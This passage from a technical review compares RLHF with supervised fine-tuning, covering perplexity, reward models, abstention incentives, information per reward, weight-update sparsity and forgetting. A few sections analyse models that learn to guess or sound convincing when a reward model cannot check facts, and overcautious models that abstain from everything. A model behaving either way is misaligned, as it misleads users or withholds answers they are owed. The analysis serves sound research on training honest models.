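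In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared how well the base models Llama 2 and OLMo and assistants built from them predicted text from nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, recent news, instructions and chats. The assistants had consistently higher perplexity, even on the chat and instruction data, which resemble what they were trained to handle. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections. The assistants improved but generally still predicted the text less well than the base models.

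Overconfidence alone could raise perplexity, so the researchers also ran a test that depends only on how a model ranks the possible next tokens. The model had to predict the last word of a story passage.

| Model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses before the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

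The RLHF models ranked the correct token lower on average. Temperature scaling could not fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Exact matches fell substantially for the small model and slightly for the large one.

These comparisons also lack an SFT control, and one of the assistants, Tülu 2, was trained on preferences with DPO instead of PPO. The results show that post-training made these models worse at predicting ordinary text, but not how much of the decline came from the reward objective. The models' failure to catch up after retraining is also limited evidence of a lasting decline, because longer retraining might have closed the gap.

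### Text anchored on fixed phrases

Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models predict their own writing well. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, however, the RLHF models' distributions were no sharper, and the models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

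To see where this certainty came from, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used a stricter sampling setting for the base models so that both kinds of model produced a similar proportion of distinct short word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of the RLHF answers to a prompt, nearly twice as often as in the base models' answers. A 25-token sequence, about a sentence long, appeared in a quarter of the RLHF answers. The researchers then aligned the answers using software designed for comparing genetic sequences. They found that the same long phrases, which they call anchor spans, recurred in the same order with more varied text between them.

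They interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint. A model that can predict it will reach certain phrases can organise a long answer around them, whereas a model that reproduces the full uncertainty of human documents may drift off course after one unlucky token. In support, they found that a linear readout of Llama 2's internal activity predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the RLHF model than for the base model.

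That test does not establish planning, because repetitive text is easier to predict several tokens ahead whether or not the model planned it, and a narrow target distribution would produce recurring phrases without any plan. Li and colleagues also argue that a model of fixed size must trade general prediction against coherent action. The two aims clearly conflict within a single context, because a model cannot both match the variety of human answers to a prompt and concentrate on the best one. It is less clear that they conflict across contexts, since a large enough model could answer instructions in one way and continue news articles in another.

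### Mixing pretraining into PPO

OpenAI tried to train InstructGPT for both reward and next-token prediction at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They call the loss of ability that comes with making a model follow people's wishes an alignment tax.

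Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds the pretraining objective to the reward objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

The first two terms average over prompts and the policy's own answers, while z is text from the pretraining corpus. The coefficient γ, unrelated to the discount factor, weights the new term. Setting it to 0 gives plain PPO, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, so each update comb‌ined a PPO gradient on generated answers with an ordinary likelihood gradient on corpus text.

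Up to a constant, the new term is −γ · KL(p ‖ π), where p is the corpus distribution. The full objective therefore contains a reverse KL to the reference model and a forward KL to the corpus. They limit different changes to the policy, because the reverse KL is computed only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. If those prompts never include a French newspaper article, a change that harms translation does not increase the reverse KL penalty unless it also alters the answers to the training prompts. The forward KL applies directly to whatever text the corpus contains.

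This helps to explain why Ouyang and colleagues found mixing more effective than a larger β. Mixing greatly reduced the drops in benchmark performance, and according to OpenAI, the mixed model even surpassed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained without mixing, and clearly preferred both models to GPT-3. Mixing therefore avoided much of the alignment tax with little effect on labellers' preferences. However, the benchmarks measure particular tasks, so the result does not show that mixing restored calibration or brought the loss on ordinary text back to its original level.

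## What a score can teach that imitation cannot

Training against a reward model can make a language model less varied in its output, less well calibrated and less accurate at predicting text. Developers accept this because people tend to prefer the resulting answers, and because in Kirk and colleagues' tests PPO had its clearest advantage over SFT on the least familiar instructions. But it isn't obvious why these benefits would require a reward model, since DPO trains the policy on the same human comparisons with a likelihood loss, without a reward model or sampling.

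### Two routes from the same comparisons

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the puzzle in terms of information. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about their source. A reward model learns about annotators only from their comparisons, and the policy learns about them only from the reward model's scores. The policy therefore cannot have more information about the annotators than the comparisons contained, and it may have less.

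Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then fits π by putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. RLHF fits r as a separate network. Suppose that this network can represent exactly the rewards that DPO can, and that both fits find the optimum. They then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the target distribution gives

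π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]) = π(y | x)

which is the policy that DPO had already found.

Sampling from the model does not help by itself either. SPIN, a self-play method, treats a human demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Swamy and colleagues show that a linear version of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. The extra term is a policy gradient in which every sample gets the same reward, so it averages to zero.

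Their experiments gave a different result. They used about 93,000 human comparisons to train models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training to rule out differences between optimisers. For offline training, they ran DPO directly on the comparisons. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

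GPT-4o judged the online model's summaries to be better, although both versions had taken the same number of gradient steps. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. The online version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the number of comparisons varied. These experiments did not use PPO, so the advantage cannot depend on PPO's clipping or its critic.

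### Explanations that did not fit

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. They say none accounts for all the results, though they do not claim to have ruled any out completely.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence or argument |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own samples is more useful | The labels come from a reward model that learned from the same comparisons, and with enough computation one could find its best policy without sampling |
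| Offline training keeps the policy less close to the reference model | The gap remained when both methods used the same regulariser |
| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Adding prompts until the training set was nearly three times as large barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from one SFT model's answers |
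| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better at predicting choices between familiar kinds of answer |

To explore the last point, the researchers compared an ordinary reward model with one that had to express its score as a sum of token log-probabilities, as DPO does. Both started from the same network and used the same data, but the second was worse at predicting which summary people had preferred and at picking the best of many new summaries. So the disadvantage arises before reinforcement learning begins, when the model learns to judge token by token.

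### Judging can be easier than producing

Their own explanation is that a model that judges text well can be simpler than one that writes it well. For example, checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

A reward model reads a finished answer, but a policy chooses the first token before the rest exists. Its score for that token has to reflect the quality of every answer that could follow. With β set to 1 and no reference model, the ideal score for token a after the partial answer s is

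Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum runs over all complete answers that begin with s followed by a. Even if r is simple, Q can be complicated. DPO has to learn something like Q directly from the comparisons. RLHF first learns r, then uses computation to work out the policy that r implies.

This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits information but not the computation needed to use it. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, but someone who knows only the rules still has to work it out. The equivalence proof does not hold in practice because it requires both fits to reach the optimum. Swamy and colleagues suggest that networks need less data to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a judge but not a policy.

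They tested this in several ways. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty by using two-word summaries, which leave a policy little to plan. On these, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

In another test, they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To predict this score well, a reward model must in effect memorise the references, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Online training did not improve the score, but more offline training raised it slightly, so the offline model still had room to improve.

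The theory predicted both results, but the evidence is narrow because all the experiments involve summarisation. The two-word test also used GPT-4o instead of human annotators, and such short summaries may leave any method little room to improve. The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons, but there was no sign of this in the available data.

The success of Fan's 2026 reward-weighted likelihood training, described earlier, suggests that the score may matter more than the algorithm. A separate judge is unlikely to help much when SFT alone nearly solves a task, as it did in the 2026 pilot for *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

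### Demonstrations of facts the model lacks

A different argument for reinforcement learning concerns what the model knows. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and lead author of the PPO paper, made it in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, reported by The Decoder. He described a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on that graph.

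Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from stored information. Another demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model lacks that fact, it learns to produce a specific title with no information about whether it is right. Although the answer is true, training on it teaches the model to make things up, or hallucinate. Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold information, if the writer answers "I don't know" to a question that the model could have answered.

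Goldberg (2023) makes the same argument in more detail, but limits it to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. Writing a short story or summarising a supplied text does not raise the same problem. He is not persuaded by the more familiar complaint that imitation penalises valid paraphrases, because SFT works well in practice.

The problem comes from the likelihood loss. Suppose demonstrators correctly answer 1,000 questions, and the model knows the answers to 600. None of the training text contains "I don't know", so an ideal SFT model gives those words no probability. On new questions like the ones it cannot answer, it spreads its probability over plausible answers. That spread may be perfectly calibrated, but every sample is still a definite answer. If the demonstrators had declined 200 questions, the model would have learned which questions people tend to decline,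 which may not be the ones it would get wrong.

Goldberg and Schulman note that the problem also affects small models trained to imitate larger ones. The small model learns to give answers even when only the larger model has the information to support them. It may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the larger model could not.

### When a score makes abstaining worthwhile

A score on the model's own attempts depends on what the model actually gets right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

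p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%, so the best policy answers above that level and abstains below it. In general, a penalty of c for wrong answers gives a threshold of c / (1 + c).

| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering, no penalty | Expected reward for answering, 3-point penalty | Best action with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |
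| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | Abstain |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it is trained only for accuracy, it answers all 100 and gets 69 right and 31 wrong on average. If it is trained with the penalty, it answers only the first 60 and gets 57 right and 3 wrong on average.

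An ordinary accuracy test would rank the second model lower, although it makes a tenth as many errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75%. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea in TruthRL, a training method that gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

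The rule works only if the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. If it could not, it would face an average chance of 69% on every question and would do best to abstain from all 100. Goldberg lists this kind of overcaution among the unsolved problems. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. The work of Kadavath and colleagues described earlier supports this view.

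The policy also has to try abstaining before a reward can reinforce it. If the reference model never says "I don't know", neither does the target distribution. If the reference model abstains 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the target distribution makes abstaining more likely than answering only when the chance of being right is below about 64%, not 75%, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that usually answers. Schulman and Goldberg therefore both suggest starting with SFT on demonstrations of uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model when to abstain.

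### A reward model that cannot check facts

The calculation assumes that the reward reflects whether an answer is true. Suppose instead that the reward model detects only a fraction d of wrong answers and scores the rest as if they were right. The expected reward for answering is then p + (1 − p)(1 − 4d), and the threshold falls from 75% to

1 − 1/(4d)

If the reward model detects half of all errors, the policy should answer whenever its confidence is at least 50%. If the reward model detects a quarter or fewer, the policy should never abstain. Errors on obscure subjects are usually the hardest to detect, so the incentive to guess is likely to be strongest on subjects about which the policy has learned least.

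Human comparisons can produce such a reward. Schulman said that RLHF relies on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right". Mitchell observes in his doctoral dissertation that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one, which leads to models optimised for rhetoric. Some of the reward models described earlier favoured plain statements over hedged ones, which would also discourage abstention.

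Even annotators who can check every fact may set the wrong confidence threshold for answering. Schulman objected that a model fitted to rankings predicts which answer is better but gives no useful measure of how much better. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and 75% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The fitted score gaps are log 9 and log 3, or about 2.2 and 1.1. A policy maximising this reward would answer whenever it was more than one-third sure, a threshold no one had chosen.

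Long answers make the problem harder. According to The Decoder, Schulman pointed out that they often mix true and false statements, and that a hundred lines of code may contain a single error. One score for the whole answer does not show which part is wrong. Goldberg proposes using a separate model, trained to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, to compare the model's answer with a human-written one. Judging whether two answers match in meaning is easier than judging whether one is true, but this method needs a trusted reference answer to every training question.

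### How much information one score contains

Likelihood training gives feedback on every token, while PPO against a reward model usually gets one score for the whole answer. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by Schulman and his colleagues, estimates the size of this difference. In a basic policy-gradient method, the update from one answer is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so any new information about what makes an answer good must come from the advantage. A right-or-wrong reward therefore provides at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, and a score with 16 distinguishable levels could provide up to four bits.

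For text, the article uses the loss, usually about one bit per token, as an upper estimate. Much of that is unpredictable detail that a model does not need to learn. Applying these estimates to several kinds of training gives the following rough limits.

| Training signal | Amount | Upper estimate of information |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, at the low end of Lambert's range | 5 trillion tokens | 5 trillion bits |
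| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million answers | 5.3 million bits |
| Thinking Machines' run on the MATH problems | 320,000 answers | 320,000 bits |
| Human comparisons for InstructGPT | about 100,000 choices | 100,000 bits |

By this estimate, the annotators' choices for InstructGPT would fit into 12.5 kilobytes, and more PPO training cannot extract more information than that from them. Most of a reward model's ability to judge new answers must therefore come from the pretrained network it starts from.

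A right-or-wrong reward provides less than one bit of information per attempt, on average, when the outcome is easy to predict. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit from each result, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets an average of 0.08 bits, and a model that always fails learns nothing from the reward.

Thinking Machines tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. In supervised training, the smallest versions ran out of capacity and fell behind full training, which updates all of the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a version that added 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion matched full training. This result would be expected if rewards carry little information, but the task may also have needed only a simple change to the model.

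*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives approximate figures for GPT-4 that imply about 3 bits of parameter storage per training token, which is compatible with pretraining supplying a few bits per token. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small runs in which a model had to memorise a random number. The results agreed with the prediction that supervised learning needs a fixed number of attempts, while learning from right-or-wrong feedback needs more as the range of numbers grows. This task is the most favourable case for supervision, because nothing in the model's earlier training can help it guess.

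The figure of one bit per answer may not hold for all reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines note that it may apply only to policy gradients, and that an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information. Rewarding each step of an answer would also provide more. Learning can still be difficult when there is little information to absorb. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, reports that reinforcement learning with very few trainable parameters often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. Its researchers instead train a larger teacher first, then have a small student learn from the teacher's feedback on every token. The two findings are compatible because Bridgewater's researchers wanted the final change to fit into a few kilobytes, far less than the smallest LoRA.

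*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning works when an answer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and yield only one bit of feedback. Part of the answer is that bits measure how many alternatives a signal rules out, not how much behaviour changes. If pretraining has given a model a thousand possible habits, ten bits are enough to pick out one, such as checking its arithmetic, which can then affect every answer. Learning when to abstain may also take few bits if the model already represents its own uncertainty.

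A score is an inefficient way to teach a new fact. An unknown ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which a demonstration can supply in one line. A model that guessed at random and received only "right" or "wrong" would need billions of attempts. The rewards in a long training run could carry enough total information for many such facts, but the model would almost never sample the right answers. Factual knowledge in a model trained with PPO therefore comes overwhelmingly from text, and the reward mainly affects which knowledge the model uses and how.

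### Negative feedback and filtered imitation

Demonstrations show a learner only what to do. Goldberg argues from learning theory that this makes the learner depend on the demonstrator's choice of examples. Someone who sees 1996, 2004 and 2020 listed as leap years may conclude that every year divisible by four is a leap year. More examples of leap years will not correct this, but a learner who proposes 1900 and hears that it is wrong discovers the exception.

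Filtered imitation, of which the rejection sampling described earlier is the simplest form, lies between SFT and PPO. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, developed a version of this method on the hypothesis that RLHF needs the reward model but not PPO. SuperHF samples a batch of answers to a prompt, for example 16, and keeps the one with the highest score. It then takes one training step on

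KL(selected answers ‖ π) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and samples again from the updated model. Both terms are forward KL divergences, so the whole loss has the form of a likelihood loss, although a score determines what the model imitates.

With a fixed pass mark, filtered imitation starts out identical to a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let k(y) be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it does not. The average imitation gradient on fresh samples, counting rejected answers as zero, is

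Σ π(y) k(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) k(y)

which is the policy gradient for the pass rate. The loss covers every token of the selected answers, but this does not supply new information at every token, because the model wrote those tokens itself. Choosing one answer out of 16 provides at most four bits, or a quarter of a bit per answer.

Mukobi and colleagues compared 100 training runs with different settings and found that reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs but only 15% of PPO runs. Of the PPO runs, 37% diverged. SuperHF also reached a higher reward than PPO when starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, though the two methods did equally well in evaluations by GPT-4. Because so many PPO runs failed, the comparison shows more about how hard this PPO setup was to tune than about how well PPO can perform. It still supports the idea that selection by a reward model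 accounts for much of the benefit of RLHF.

However, filtering discards information about how bad the rejected answers were, which matters for teaching a model to abstain. Suppose a model guesses at a question 16 times, with a 30% chance of being right each time. At least one guess will be right with 99.7% probability, so a filter that keeps the best answer will almost always keep a lucky guess. Imitating that guess teaches the model to answer questions it doesn't know. With the 3-point penalty, the same 16 attempts would typically include about five right answers and eleven wrong ones, totaling −28 points. PPO would still reinforce the lucky guesses, but the penalties for the wrong ones would discourage guessing in general.

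Goldberg concludes that teaching a model to be truthful about its own knowledge requires reinforcement learning, but he uses the term for any method that relies on an external score. Developers could teach this without PPO by testing a model several times on each question, writing "I don't know" as the target wherever most attempts fail, and then applying ordinary SFT. The loss would be the same as in pretraining, but the training text would depend on what this particular model gets right.

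## How far the weights, knowledge and abilities move

A reward carries much less information than a demonstration, which is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to leave most of a pretrained model unchanged. How much the model appears to change depends on what researchers compare before and after training, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and a model can keep a skill that it no longer shows by default.

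### How many weights change

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. The training used seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

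The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The small normalisation layers hardly changed. The changes were also almost full rank, so a low-rank method such as LoRA could not reproduce them exactly.

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting model with those weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that rewards individual steps. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched the originals to within the same tolerance. This doesn't yet reduce the compute needed for training, because finding out which weights to freeze takes a full run. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

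Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the main cause was training on text close to what the model already writes.

| Training | Text the model learned from | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Mistral 7B | Its own samples | 81% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | Its own samples | 69% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Its own samples, filtered for correctness | 91% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Answers close to its own, after SFT | 81% |
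| DPO, Zephyr 7B | Less familiar answers | 8% |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Demonstrations from elsewhere | 7% |

Training with a likelihood loss on the model's own filtered answers also changes few weights, so reward maximisation is not the cause. The KL penalty is not the cause either, since in a test with GRPO, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

### Small updates and coarse numbers

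Later work traced many of the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a weight w keeps its stored value unless it moves by roughly |w|/256, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. With Adam, the usual optimiser, one update changes a weight by about the learning rate, which is typically 0.000003 in reinforcement learning. Changing the stored value would therefore take about 26 updates in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.0001, one update would be enough.

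In the GRPO runs, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of stored values didn't change between steps. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small updates can add up and eventually change the stored values. Developers can't simply raise the learning rate to make updates larger, because training became unstable above about 0.000005.

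In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in float32, a more precise format. The models performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged. The unchanged share also depends on how large a change must be to count. Near a weight of 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance. Under a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share in their PPO model drops from 81% to 52%.

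Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights with a test designed for bfloat16. They found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the difference, which supports the rounding explanation. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain the difference, because repeated updates in the same direction would accumulate in the more precise copy of the weights, so something must also be directing the larger updates to particular weights.

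Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the weight matrices in a way that left the network's outputs unchanged. The researchers conclude that the pretrained network's structure steers reinforcement learning away from the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions, whereas SFT changes those weights.

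The explanations are partly compatible. Training on familiar text with a low learning rate produces small updates, and rounding to bfloat16 then hides many of them. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked a model through PPO training and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell as training continued. Whether a weight changed is therefore weak evidence of whether reinforcement learning altered or damaged the knowledge associated with it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several measures of weight change, and none predicted forgetting well.

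### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with its chat version more directly, by looking at their token choices. They had Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and partial answer, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

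The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly about style or safety. "Thank", "However" and "Here" set the tone or structure of an answer, while "sorry" and "cannot" began refusals. Words that carried facts rarely changed. In one answer about a dog breed, given the chat model's opening words, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

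Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. As a further test, they prompted base models with a general instruction and three example answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt and no fine-tuning, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on a broad set of requests.

Imitation is enough to produce most of this change, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of reward training in particular. Lin and colleagues ran the same comparison on Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had SFT but no RLHF, and saw similar shifts in similar words.

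The high agreement also understates how differently the models behave. At every position, the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. Generating on its own, it might have answered the question with more questions and never reached a point where "Chihuahua" was the obvious next word. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of agreement, the chance of agreement on all of the first 20 would be about 0.6%. Some tokens also matter far more than others, as when replacing "Sure" with "Sorry" reverses the answer.

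Comparing top choices also hides changes in probability. If the base model gives its top word a probability of 40% and the tuned model gives the same word 99%, the method records no change, even though most of the variety is gone. Lin and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the losses of diversity and text prediction described earlier. It supports the narrower claim that the tuned model's answers to ordinary questions seldom depend on facts that the base model would have ranked low.

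### Skills outside the training task

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much a model forgets after SFT and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with the same prompts for SFT and for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

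Comparing a single run of each method could have been misleading, because a model trained with gentler settings usually forgets less but also learns less. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost level with GRPO but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

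*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following instructions with checkable formats (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). It was then tested on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT data consisted of correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table gives the results for the two largest models, in percentage points.

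| Model and training | Gain on IFEval | Gain on MMLU | Gain on Countdown | Loss elsewhere after IFEval | Loss elsewhere after MMLU | Loss elsewhere after Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 11.1 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 14.6 | 60.4 | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 8.4 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

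GRPO lost almost nothing outside the target task, except for Llama on IFEval. SFT gained more on IFEval but lost 14.6 points or more elsewhere after training on either of the other tasks. SFT's learning rate explains part of this loss. In separate runs that trained models on their own correct answers, cutting the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the models then never reached the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

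Chen and colleagues then tested which feature of GRPO protected old skills. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, again except for Llama on IFEval. REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model caused substantial forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it. This method still uses the SFT loss, so the protection seems to come from on-policy data, even when slightly out of date.

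Penalising mistakes doesn't explain the difference either. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that learned only from correct samples, and the two forgot about equally little. An offline method that did learn from wrong answers, written by another model, forgot about as much as SFT.

Both teams conclude that on-policy data matter most, but Chen and colleagues also credit the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, and Lambert explains their result in the same terms. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Forward KL moves probability from the old peak to the new one, while reverse KL shifts the second peak into place and leaves the old one largely intact. But the forward-KL samples came only from the new task, so the data included no examples of the old knowledge. Maximum likelihood on a mixture of old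 and new text would have favoured keeping the old peak, which is the idea behind mixing pretraining text into PPO.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from those of the starting model. They measure this distance as KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one. Surprisingly, the distance predicts losses on unrelated tasks, even though they measure it only on prompts from the new task.

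The researchers worked out the link between KL and forgetting on a small network that they could train to completion many times. The network was given a handwritten digit and had to name any digit with the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. It had earlier learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. Across training methods, a curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), explained 93%, and the measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%.

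The parity task also shows why SFT can move a model further than it needs to. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and odd digits the other 20%. The smallest change that makes it always right, measured by KL(π ‖ π₀), is to drop the odd digits and rescale, which gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". The divergence is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If a teacher labels every such picture "8", SFT makes the network just as accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

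Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained with SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained with SFT on answers from a reinforcement-learning model forgot roughly as much as the model that produced the answers. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns rather than the loss used to train it.

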